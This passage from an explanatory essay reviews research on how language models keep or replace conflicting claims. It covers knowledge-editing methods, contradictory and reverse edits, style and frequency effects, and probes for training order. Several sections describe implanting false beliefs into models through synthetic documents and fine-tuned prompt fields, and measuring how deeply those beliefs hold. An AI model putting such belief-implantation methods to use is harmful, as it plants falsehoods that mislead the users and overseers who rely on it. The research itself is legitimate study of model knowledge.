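Primacy bias in this sense makes a model worse at learning later data but, unlike the primacy effect in human judgment, doesn't make it favour the earlier of two conflicting claims. A model with this problem might learn about Lind slowly and still name him at the end. The bias also depends on the model's size relative to the amount of data it receives, so tests on models with up to a billion weights do not establish how much it matters in the far larger models that most people use.

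### How to tell whether a belief is gone

An experimenter could take two identical copies of a model, train one on texts about Okafor and the other on unrelated texts, and then teach both about Lind in the same way. If the first copy has lost its belief in Okafor, the two should respond alike to questions about her. Without the second copy, it would be hard to tell whether an answer about Okafor reflected an old belief or came from a guess, a tendency to agree or familiarity with the wording.

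The questions should cover all three parts of a model belief, and some should be about a third person who never appeared in training. If the first copy agrees that Okafor is the head but always addresses the head's letters to Lind, it affirms the old claim but doesn't use it when writing letters.

The experimenter could also test relearning by giving both copies a few texts about Okafor and comparing how quickly they start naming her. If the first copy learns faster, it has probably kept something from its earlier training. Psychologists have long used faster relearning, which they call savings, to show that people retain material they can't recall.

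A stronger test would try to bring back the old answer without mentioning Okafor again. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples restored other forgotten knowledge. If training on old facts about other institutes made the first copy, but not the second, name Okafor, the belief must have survived in some form. Changes to the weights could provide similar evidence, and researchers have also found traces of old knowledge after knowledge edits. But the experimenter can't just reverse all the later training, because that would restore the old model whether or not the belief had survived.

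These tests can more easily show that a belief has survived than that it is gone. Even if nine ways of asking reveal no trace of Okafor, a tenth might. A reasonable standard for concluding that a belief is gone is that the two copies remain indistinguishable across many kinds of question and after further training. The last condition matters because old facts sometimes returned as training continued in Palit and colleagues' experiments, so a single check straight after fine-tuning could mislead.

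A model can retain a trace of an earlier claim without still believing it. It may have kept the information that many web pages named Okafor, just as people can remember a claim they know was withdrawn. Measurements inside the network might show which claim the model learned later, but they would not show which one it relies on. If the model reports that older pages list Okafor but addresses its letters to Lind, it has replaced the belief and kept a record of the earlier claim. The replacement is incomplete if the model still sometimes writes to Okafor.

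## What happens when contradictory edits follow one another

Knowledge editing is based on the assumption that the latest claim should override earlier ones. When the Harwick Institute appoints Lind to replace Okafor, a developer edits the model to name Lind, and if Okafor returns a year later, the developer edits it again to name Okafor. Experiments on successive edits can test whether a developer is able to carry out this policy, but not whether the policy is good.

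An edit specifies a subject *s*, a relation *r*, an old object *o* and a new object *o′*:

*(s, r, o → o′)*

In this case the subject is the Harwick Institute, the relation is "head", the old object is Okafor and the new object is Lind. The developer writes the subject and relation as a prompt, and the editing method changes the weights to make the new object the most probable completion.

### How editing methods change the weights

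Plain fine-tuning takes gradient steps on the prompt and its new completion, without first locating where the model stores the fact. ROME first finds the layer that matters most for the answer. It treats part of that layer as a lookup table that maps a key, produced by the subject's name, to a value containing the model's information about the subject. ROME then calculates a value that would produce the new answer and changes the weights so that the key returns it. MEMIT does the same across several layers and for many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change.

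Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, give the formula for MEMIT's change to one layer. For a single fact, it implies

*new value = old value + c × (target − old value)*

where *c* is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the key is unlike the keys of the knowledge that MEMIT is trying to preserve. This is the same kind of step as in the single-number model of training. If *c* is 0.9 and a second edit gives the same key a new target, a tenth of the value left by the first edit remains. The key depends mainly on the subject, however, so an edit about the Harwick Institute does little to what the model stores under "Jonas Lind".

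### Reverse and composite edits

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of contradictory edits, compared three kinds of edit pairs. One kind, the coverage edit, changes the same subject and relation twice, as when a developer replaces Okafor with Lind and then Lind with someone else.

In a reverse edit, the second edit contradicts the first by changing the inverse relation. For example, the first changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then stop treating Jacques as Marie's husband.

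In a composite edit, the contradiction depends on a third fact that neither edit mentions. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, Li and colleagues expect the model to give German as the play's language after both edits.

Their conflict score is the share of cases in which the new fact is more probable than the old one after both edits. They compute it once with the wording of the second edit and once with a wording closer to the first. For the reverse edit, the latter wording compares "Maurice's husband is Jacques" with "Marie's husband is Jacques". Conflict magnitude is the percentage of the old fact's probability that the second edit removed. The table shows results for GPT-J.

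| Method | Coverage: old fact's probability removed | Reverse: old fact's probability removed | Reverse: new fact preferred, first edit's wording | Composite: new fact preferred, first edit's wording | Composite: linking fact's probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 97% | 4% | 89% | 90% |
| MEND | 82% | 61% | 6% | 74% | 43% |
| ROME | 94% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 81% |
| MEMIT | 89% | −1% | 0% | 49% | 65% |

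When both edits concerned the same question, the model usually favoured the later claim. After these "coverage edits", the new answer was more probable than the old one in at least 96 per cent of cases with every method. Some methods worked less well on the smaller GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT removed only 32 per cent of the old answer's probability.

ROME and MEMIT failed on reverse edits. The second edit changed what the model stored under "Jacques" but left the claim stored under "Marie" as probable as before. Fine-tuning removed most of the old claim's probability, but part of this drop may reflect general damage to the model, since fine-tuning also cut the probability it gave to Shakespeare having written *Hamlet* by 90 per cent.

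Li and colleagues score composite edits on the assumption that the second edit should override the first, and that the older belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* should survive both. A model could instead accept both edits and conclude that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*. Lexicographic revision, the rule that most favours recent inputs, would do this, because the belief about authorship is older than either edit. Li and colleagues count the loss of that belief as damage. Their ranking is sensible for *Hamlet*, but the edits themselves don't imply it.

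### Knowledge distortion

Reversing an edit may not restore the model. Li and colleagues tested this with round edits, which change an answer and then change it back. They used questions with several correct answers, such as where a general named James Lovelace was educated, and measured how the edits affected the correct answers that neither edit had mentioned. They call these effects knowledge distortion. One measure compares the model's relative probabilities for all the correct answers before and after the two edits. Another, the ignore rate, is the share of the unmentioned correct answers that became less probable.

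With GPT-J, the restored answer was more probable than the temporary one in over 99 per cent of cases. But when the temporary answer resembled the correct ones, the ignore rate was 57 per cent for MEMIT, 67 per cent for ROME, 91 per cent for MEND and 96 per cent for fine-tuning. When it didn't, the rates for MEMIT and ROME rose to 72 and 79 per cent. A model can therefore return to its original answer after losing much of what it knew about the question.

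Li and colleagues reduced the distortion by writing several correct answers into the model together. In the harder cases, this cut MEMIT's ignore rate from 72 to 4 per cent, but the restored answer then came out ahead only 80 per cent of the time. The developer also has to know the other answers. According to *SetKE* (2025), editing methods generally assume that a subject and relation have one object, but the Roman Empire, for example, spanned several continents. Two edits naming different continents would not contradict each other, so letting the second overwrite the first would introduce an error.

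### Rolling back the earlier edit

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, proposed removing the earlier edit before making the new one. Their system keeps a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, and stores the weight change that each edit caused. When a request arrives, it follows these steps:

1. It converts the request into a subject, relation and object.
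2. If the graph already contains exactly that fact, it does nothing.
3. If the graph has a different object for the same subject and relation, it subtracts the stored weight change for the old edit and deletes the old entry.
4. It adds the new fact to the graph and edits the model.

For a reversible relation such as marriage, the system also constructs the reverse fact, checks it for conflicts and edits it into the model. It adds related facts from the graph as well.

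Zhang and colleagues tested the system by having three simulated users give different answers to the same question, one after another. With MEMIT alone, GPT-J gave the last answer 99 per cent of the time, but it correctly answered only 54 per cent of reversed questions and 38 per cent of questions that needed a further step of reasoning. It kept only 33 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions. With the full system, it correctly answered 86 per cent of the reversed questions and 70 per cent of the reasoning questions, and kept 98 per cent of its unrelated answers, but it gave the last answer only 83 per cent of the time. On a newer model, Qwen2-7B, MEMIT alone left almost all unrelated answers intact, so repeated edits don't always do such damage.

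The system also edits reverse and related facts into the model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rollback. These additions probably explain most of the gain on reversed questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to errors in converting requests and to gaps in the graph.

Rollback also works only for changes that the system has stored. If the model learned about Okafor in pretraining, the system has no separate weight change to subtract. The graph entries as described have no dates, so the system deletes the old claim after a succession just as it does after an error.

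Conflicting edits can also be made at the same time. Zheng and colleagues studied organisations that each edit their own copy of a model and then merge the changes. When 1,000 pairs of edits conflicted within one round, the merged model gave the answer the experimenters wanted to keep in 37 per cent of cases. They raised this to 78 per cent by choosing one edit from each pair, for instance on a first-come, first-served basis, and reinforcing it with related facts. That rule settles which edit to keep, but it keeps a false one if that arrives first. For conflicts between rounds, Zheng and colleagues assume that the later edit overwrites the earlier one.

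### Repeated edits with newer methods

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested that assumption on Llama 3 8B with three recent editing methods. They edited in the correct answers to 1,000 questions, then false answers to the same questions, and then the correct answers again. For example, they replaced the model's own answer about who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene with John Russell Hind, then Karl Ludwig Harding, then Hind again. After each round, the model had to choose between competing answers in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it chose the answer from the latest edit.

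| Method | Correct answers | False answers | Correct answers again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The unedited model already chose the correct answer 33.7 per cent of the time, so the first round of RLEdit and UltraEdit changed its choices very little. Yet when the model edited with RLEdit answered freely, it gave the new answer word for word 72.5 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance, and it resembles the finding that fine-tuned models state a new answer but still confirm the old one.

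The low scores in the second round may partly reflect the false targets, because a wrong name for an asteroid's discoverer conflicts with what the model has already learned. The first and third rounds are a fairer comparison, since they have the same targets. AlphaEdit, which limits its changes to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 57 per cent in the third. Gu and colleagues conclude that contradictory edits leave lasting residues. But by the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit also damages general performance as edits accumulate. Separating the effect of contradiction from the effect of accumulated edits would require a comparison in which the second round consists of 1,000 unrelated edits.

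Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo 50 of 100 edits without a copy of the original model or a record of the edits. An edit tends to show up in the strongest patterns of the changed weight matrix. Jiang and colleagues removed these patterns to estimate the original answers, then trained gates to weaken only the parts linked to the 50 chosen facts. They compared this method with editing the estimated answers back in.

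Across four editing methods and two sets of facts, re-editing Llama 3 8B restored the original model's next word for 38 to 76 per cent of the chosen facts, and the gates did so for 41 to 76 per cent. Both approaches also disturbed some of the 50 edits that should have stayed in place. Results were often better on older models. For Llama 3, the estimate of the original answers was often wrong, so part of the difficulty is not knowing what to restore.

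Edits can interfere with each other even when they don't contradict. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that methods such as ROME and MEMIT do much worse when editing two related facts about the same person, because the facts' keys are so similar. *EAMET* (2025) compared methods on 10,000 simultaneous edits, and most became less accurate as the number of facts per subject grew. So when contradictory edits about one subject fail, the contradiction may not be the cause.

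*MuEdit* (2026) measures how much groups of edits interfere with each other and chooses an order that reduces the interference. This may produce a better model, but the order then depends on interference instead of on which claim is newer. In a preliminary test in *FABLE* (2026), a model learned two conflicting descriptions of each of 100 subjects with only a slight decline in performance. But a model that learns both descriptions, instead of replacing one with the other, may end up with contradictory beliefs. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) proposes measuring how often a model contradicts itself, for example by calling Paris the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another. It found that editing often increased such conflicts among related facts.

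### Comparing an edited model with a Bayesian one

These tests mostly measure whether the new answer prevails over the old one. Hase and colleagues asked how confident the model should be in each answer and in everything that depends on it. Nobody knows the exact confidence levels that would be right for real facts, so they built an artificial world and calculated them there.

They took 100,000 facts about real people, places and things from the database Wikidata and turned each into ten simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six of the ten gave the main answer, and the rest could give others. The facts covered ten relations in five linked pairs. For instance, where a person studied affected their likely occupation, and place of birth affected citizenship. They also included statements that a sentence was true or false, and sentences combined using "and",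 "or" or "not". They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

The standard of comparison was a Bayesian model that learned from the same sentences by counting. It starts with a count of 1 for each possible answer and adds 1 for each sentence that gives it:

*credence in an answer = (1 + sentences giving that answer) / (number of possible answers + all sentences on the question)*

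Suppose Green studied at one of five universities, and seven sentences say it was Yale and three say Harvard. The credence in Yale is 8/15, or 0.53, and in Harvard 4/15, or 0.27. An edit to Harvard counts as adding just enough Harvard sentences to raise the credence in Harvard to 0.95. That takes 205 here, because (4 + 205)/(15 + 205) is 0.95.

The Bayesian model then recalculates Green's likely occupation. If 70 per cent of people from Harvard are lawyers and 20 per cent of people from the other universities are, the credence that Green is a lawyer should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.68.

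Hase and colleagues edited the language model with 40 gradient steps on a small set of added weights, a method very similar to ROME. They ran 5,000 test cases. The table shows the results for all cases and for those where the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to the linked question. The error is the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian credence.

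| Question | Answers matching the Bayesian model, before → after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, all cases | 96% → 100% | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Linked fact, all cases | 93% → 76% | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Edited fact, linked answer should change | 90% → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Linked fact, linked answer should change | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |

The edits succeeded on the exact prompt and barely affected facts about other subjects, but almost never changed a linked answer that should have changed. For example, after an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, the model's answer for her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't.

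The model also assigned different probabilities to a fact and to the statement that the fact was true. These probabilities should be equal, but they differed by 0.40 on average before editing and 0.52 afterwards. Most of this incoherence existed before editing, so the editing method can't have caused all of it. The model was also very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

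The standard is more demanding than it would be for real people. In this artificial world, a person's occupation depends only on their university whenever the two are linked, so the Bayesian model gives no extra weight to sentences that directly state Coates's occupation. A biographer who had read ten sentences about her occupation and then learned that she had studied elsewhere would probably keep the occupation. The 1 per cent figure shows that the edit did not spread along a known link, but with real facts it could sometimes be right for an edit not to spread.

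Hase and colleagues reset the Bayesian model after each case, so they did not test contradictory edits in sequence. Under their counting rule, raising the credence in Yale to 0.95 after the edit to Harvard would take another 4,020 sentences, about twenty times as many as the first edit. An editor that makes both changes with the same 40 steps does not account for this difference, and neither does Jeffrey's rule when its inputs are new credences.

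### What a failed edit shows

Reverse edits give the clearest evidence of a flaw in the method. If Jacques's only spouse is now Maurice, he can't still be Marie's husband, so a method that leaves the old claim untouched has failed by any standard. ROME and MEMIT fail this way because they attach each change to a subject. A developer can partly make up for this by also editing the reverse fact, as Zhang and colleagues did.

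Other failures come from assuming that one prompt and one answer determine everything that should follow. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which doesn't determine whether both are American, Canadian or from a third country. A test that demanded one of these answers would measure agreement with its designer. Composite edits have a milder form of this problem, because the designer has to decide that Shakespeare still wrote *Hamlet* after the edit.

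Even when an edit has clear consequences, it isn't obvious why a few gradient steps on one answer should teach them to the model. Hase and colleagues point out that pretraining uses a fixed collection of text and that fine-tuning on human ratings uses fixed judgments. Neither requires a model to practise revising its beliefs as new information arrives. Training may therefore make "Harvard" more likely after one prompt without using any ability the model has to reason about what a different university would imply. The improvement Zhang and colleagues got by adding related facts fits this explanation, but the model may only have memorised more answers.

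These failures aren't evidence against the policy of letting the latest claim win. A perfect editing method wouldn't be evidence for it either, because it would write lies into the model as reliably as corrections. Most editing tests can't detect this problem, because they replace true answers with false ones and score the false answer as a success. Earlier work that Hase and colleagues cite found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so high scores on these tests may also overstate how well editing corrects errors. A test of the policy would have to include successions, corrections, lies and unresolved disagreements, and score the model against the facts instead of the last edit.

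## What besides order decides which claim a model keeps

A model doesn't always keep the last claim it trained on, so something besides order must also matter. To find out what, an experimenter can mix the texts about Okafor with the texts about Lind in a single training run, so that neither group comes later.

### Conflicting texts in a single training run

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, did this with 1,000 invented people. They gave each person two sets of details that disagreed about birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. One set appeared in five biographies in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and the other in five biographies in another style, such as that of a novel. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model, on all the biographies together. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to short statements of the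 two versions:

*Pr(A, B) = share of test statements for which style A's version is more probable than style B's*

A pairwise preference score of 50 per cent means that the model has no preference between the styles.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report, novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper, social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling, poor spelling | 59.5% |
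| Scientific report, social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper, scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media, novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal and correctly spelled texts. The wording of the test doesn't explain this, because the preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test statements were in the style of a novel. Three other models, two of them trained and tested in Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media. In one model family, this preference was stronger in larger models.

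These preferences are weak, however. A reader who trusted newspapers even slightly more than novels, and had no other basis for choosing, would pick the newspaper's version every time and score 100 per cent. We would see a score of 64 per cent if style decided 28 per cent of cases and a coin toss decided the rest. The score also does not reflect margins, so a version that wins by 0.31 to 0.30 counts as much as one that wins by 0.90 to 0.05.

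### What happens to the losing claim

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied the internals of models that had learned two conflicting claims. They trained four small models on biographies of 1,000 invented people with two biographies each and 1,000 people with one each. The two biographies of a person differed only in the university or employer. Neither training order nor style distinguished the two versions, and each model gave the second version for about half of the people who had two.

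A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the prediction. A method called the logit lens converts the state of an earlier layer into a prediction, as if the model stopped there. In the GPT-2 XL model trained on conflicting biographies, the prediction became steadily more certain through the middle of its 48 layers, as it did in a comparison model trained on only one version of each biography. From about layer 40, the comparison model's prediction became even more certain, but the prediction of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain as competing answers gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

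Pham and colleagues then tried to make each model switch to the answer it had not given. They worked on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. One method copied the state of some heads from the comparison model. It often worked, but that doesn't prove the first model had stored the losing answer, which may have come from the comparison model, since that model had learned it.

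Two other methods used only what was already in the model. One switched off the 30 heads that contributed most to the winning answer. The other multiplied by five the output of the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing answer. The table shows how often the model then switched answers, for the invented people and for a set of real facts with false alternatives.

| Model | Invented people: heads switched off | Invented people: heads amplified | Real facts: heads switched off | Real facts: heads amplified |
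|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65% | 96% | 43% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 92% | 46% | 57% |
| OPT 2.7B | 48% | 99% | 52% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43% | 84% | 33% | 48% |

Switching attention heads off is the more convincing test, because it only removes support for the winning answer. If the model then gives the other answer, it must have kept some information about it. Amplifying heads worked more often, but it pushes the model towards a particular answer.

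Real facts were harder to switch. Pham and colleagues found fewer attention heads that served only one of the two answers for these facts, perhaps because both answers appeared in many other contexts during pretraining. To look for a general mechanism for handling conflicts, they selected the heads that mattered in at least half of all cases. Replacing the states of these heads changed at most 52 per cent of answers about invented people and 29 per cent of answers about real facts. They think it more likely that each claim has its own pathway and that the model gives whichever answer has the stronger signal. But they examined only attention heads, not the parts of each layer that editing methods such as ROME treat as a store of facts.

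If this is right, a model that names Lind may still have a working pathway to Okafor, and a differently worded question could lead it to name her instead. None of the four views supports this outcome for an undated contradiction. A properly undecided model would express uncertainty however the question was worded, instead of confidently naming Lind in one context and Okafor in another.

### How often and when a claim appears

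Web pages naming Okafor may outnumber those naming Lind, so frequency could matter as much as order. To study such effects, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models with up to a billion weights on English Wikipedia. They first labelled the people, places and other things that each passage mentions, even when it uses only a phrase such as "the team", so they can look up which training steps used text that mentions both the subject of a question and its answer.

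In tests every 20,000 steps, the largest model recalled frequent facts better overall but also forgot more of them. Between tests, it forgot about 5 per cent of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times, and it learned 8 per cent of those whose subject and answer had appeared together at most ten times. It may have forgotten more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them and so had more to forget.

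The model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. In the single-number model of training, such small steps barely change a belief. Perhaps earlier training had already brought many right answers close to being the model's top choice, so a small change was enough. The model learned most about countries late in training, but most about religions somewhat earlier.

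Wikipedia contains few contradictions, so Gottesman and colleagues introduced them in the prompt. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. After 10,000 training steps, it repeated the false answer in 58 to 78 per cent of cases. Later in training it did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps. It was also less likely to repeat a false answer that had often appeared with the subject. The prompt more easily overrode facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training.

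This resembles what the third view recommends, with frequency in place of entrenchment. But the model could be just as hard to correct if the many pages naming Okafor had all copied one mistake. And these were statements in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well frequent facts would survive further training that contradicts them.

### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues did test such training, using 24 false claims ranging from believable to absurd. They implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models above.

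| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

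Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, which is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After teaching a model that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

The second is resistance to challenge. They told the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

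The third is internal representation, tested by training a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity) to separate true statements from false ones and then applying it to the implanted claims.

On all three measures, most of the implanted claims behaved much like ordinary knowledge. The models used them in practical tasks and estimates, and usually defended them in argument. The probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Extra reasoning rarely led a version of Qwen3 32B to change its position, even when the model was told to look for contradictions.

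The models applied egregious claims less consistently, often recognised them as false when criticising a text, and were more likely to give them up under pressure. A stricter probe also found differences among the other claims. To build it, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any single internal direction that separated true from false. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims the probe identified, because the probe may have detected quirks of the generated documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

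Before implanting each false claim, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how successfully claims were implanted. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted success less well. Implausible claims also needed more varied documents. When the model trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, seeing each one more often, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while belief in more plausible claims held up.

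The direction of these results fits Delgrande's rule for accepting reports, but the change is larger than the rule supports, because the documents for each claim count as little more than one report. Among plausible claims, the latest won, as the second view recommends, even though it was false. Only the least plausible claims met anything like the resistance the third view calls for.

### Claims placed in the prompt

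A model reads its prompt after all its training, so a rule based only on recency would give the prompt the most weight. But Slocum and colleagues found that models tend to abandon claims from an ordinary prompt under pressure. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make models keep such claims more reliably. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about roughly 1,000 mostly false claims, placing each claim in a marked field before its documents. They then put new false claims in the same field and asked the model questions about them.

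Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. For simple questions, it was 9 per cent before the fine-tuning, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When they asked about consequences of a claim or for estimates that depended on it, the model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on that one claim, except for events later than its training data.

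The beliefs were weaker than fine-tuned ones when a question assumed the true claim, or when a user objected twice that reliable sources contradicted them. Egregious claims and claims about events after the training data held up least well. The result for later events is surprising, since the model had no earlier belief about them to overcome. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that, because it had no earlier belief, the model attributed these claims to the prompt instead of treating them as its own knowledge.

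They also checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" became more prominent in the model's internal activity while it answered. These words did not become more prominent in the fine-tuned model, so it may not have been hiding disbelief. However, the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the model did less well on false claims from two public collections. The latest claim can therefore have a large effect and still be less stable than one repeated in thousands of training documents.

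### Claims that contradict what the model knew

Plausibility is different from earlier knowledge, since the claim that Lind heads the institute may be plausible to a model whether or not the model has learned about Okafor. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) compared facts that a model had already learned with facts that it hadn't.

They took 2,000 real facts, 400 for each of five relations such as capitals and authors, and replaced every answer with a wrong one. They then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the result. The model first memorised pairs such as "Germany" and "Paris", joined by a meaningless symbol, and then trained on ordinary questions, which taught it what the symbol stood for. Before this training, the model answered 30 per cent of the original questions correctly. The table shows what it answered afterwards.

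| Answer after training | Facts the model had known | Facts it had not known |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer, alone or with the true one | 66.3% | 55.6% |
| Only the true answer | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model produced false answers more often for facts it had already known than for facts it had not. Perhaps it had been trained on more text about those subjects and so could more easily learn something new about them. But earlier knowledge sometimes left the true answer in place beside the false one. The model produced both answers for 37.2 per cent of the known facts and only the false answer for 29.1 per cent. Overall, it still produced the true answer for about half of the known facts.

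This counts against a simple version of either the second or the third view as a description of models. The model usually learned the later claim, but it often kept the earlier one too. Wu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unrelated facts, so some of the lost answers may reflect general damage from training. The first test also seems to have missed some of what the model knew, because after training only on false answers, the model correctly answered 7.1 per cent of the questions classed as "unknown".

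### Signs of reliability

Under the fourth view, a model may prefer newspapers to novels if newspapers are more reliable. Li and colleagues tested where such preferences come from. They suspected that a model learns which features distinguish texts that agree with other texts, and then learns more from texts with those features.

Some biographies began with the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For one set of people, most of the other biographies, which named no newspaper, agreed with group A's version. For a second set, the model saw only one biography from each group, and the two conflicted. When these other biographies in the first set were evenly divided between the two versions, the model had no preference between the groups in the second. As the majority for group A grew, the model increasingly favoured group A's claims about the second set.

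The model also learned to prefer one group of newspapers over another when they differed only in whether their volume numbers were below or above 1,000. A date could perhaps serve as a similar cue. The cue's position seems to matter. In a related test, the model's internal states distinguished the two groups of newspapers when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A model reads from left to right, so a source named at the end cannot affect how it processes the claim. A developer who wants a model to use dates or sources should therefore put them before the claim.

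Li and colleagues eliminated the preference for newspapers over novels by dividing the supporting biographies evenly between the two, and reversed it by making nine in ten agree with the novels. They did not run a similar experiment on pretraining, so it is still uncertain where the original preference came from.

Copied texts can mislead a model that learns in this way. Suppose there are two possible answers, each source is right 80 per cent of the time, and nine texts give one answer while a tenth gives the other. If all ten are independent, the odds on the majority's answer are 4⁹/4, or 65,536 to 1. If the nine texts copied one source, the odds are even. A model that counts agreement would treat the nine texts' sites as reliable in both cases, and might then rely on them about other institutes too.

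More direct signs of reliability had surprisingly little effect in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the models believed the claims equally often. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim clearly. This need not conflict with what Li and colleagues found, because all the documents about a claim agreed in these experiments, so the model did not have to choose between conflicting documents with different sources.

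Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also listed the false parts. Both weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them did not make use of that ability.

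An instruction to pretend was much better at preventing belief. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by telling it to act as if a false claim were true, it did not believe the claim once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where the model still showed some belief in the more plausible claims.

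So models respond to features that often go with reliability, such as formal style and agreement between texts, but they can ignore an explicit statement that a text is false. They fall well short of the fourth view, which requires a learner to discount a claim when it has good reason to distrust the source. A developer who knows that the later texts about Lind are lies would do better to remove them from the training data than to label them as false.

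## Whether a model can tell when it learned something

A model may train on undated texts that name Okafor and later on undated texts that name Lind. It can use that order as a clue to which claim is newer only if its network keeps some trace of when it learned each one.

### Traces of training order in the network

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such a trace. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born, and replaced every name with a meaningless string so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on one group after another, with five passes through each. They therefore knew when the model had trained on each string.

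Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the network a question that had not appeared in training, such as what a string meant, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They averaged the activations for all the strings in each group to get one point per group. Plotted in two suitably chosen dimensions, the six points lay on a straight line in the order the groups were trained on. Four separate runs with different strings and test questions gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model already had this shared direction, since fine-tuning on different data would be unlikely to create the same one each time.

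Averages can line up even if the individual cases overlap heavily. So the researchers also trained probes to tell strings in the first group from strings in the last, and tested them on strings the probes had not been trained on. The probes were right over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was about 80 per cent when the invented names were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the training sentences were more varied. Probes were less accurate at telling neighbouring groups apart, especially early ones.

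A probe's success doesn't show that the model itself can use the information the probe detects. To test whether it can, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned in two stages, then trained it to report which stage a string came from. It answered correctly for about 80 per cent of the strings they had left out of this extra training. The model can therefore learn to report the stage, but the test doesn't show that it uses this information when answering ordinary questions.

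### What the signal measures

The line could reflect when the model first trained on a group or when it last did. To test this, the researchers repeated one of the earlier groups as a seventh stage. That group's point moved to the most recent end of the line, so the line is not simply a record of first exposure. A point's position also depends on the amount of training, since giving one group fifteen passes instead of five moved its point further towards the recent end.

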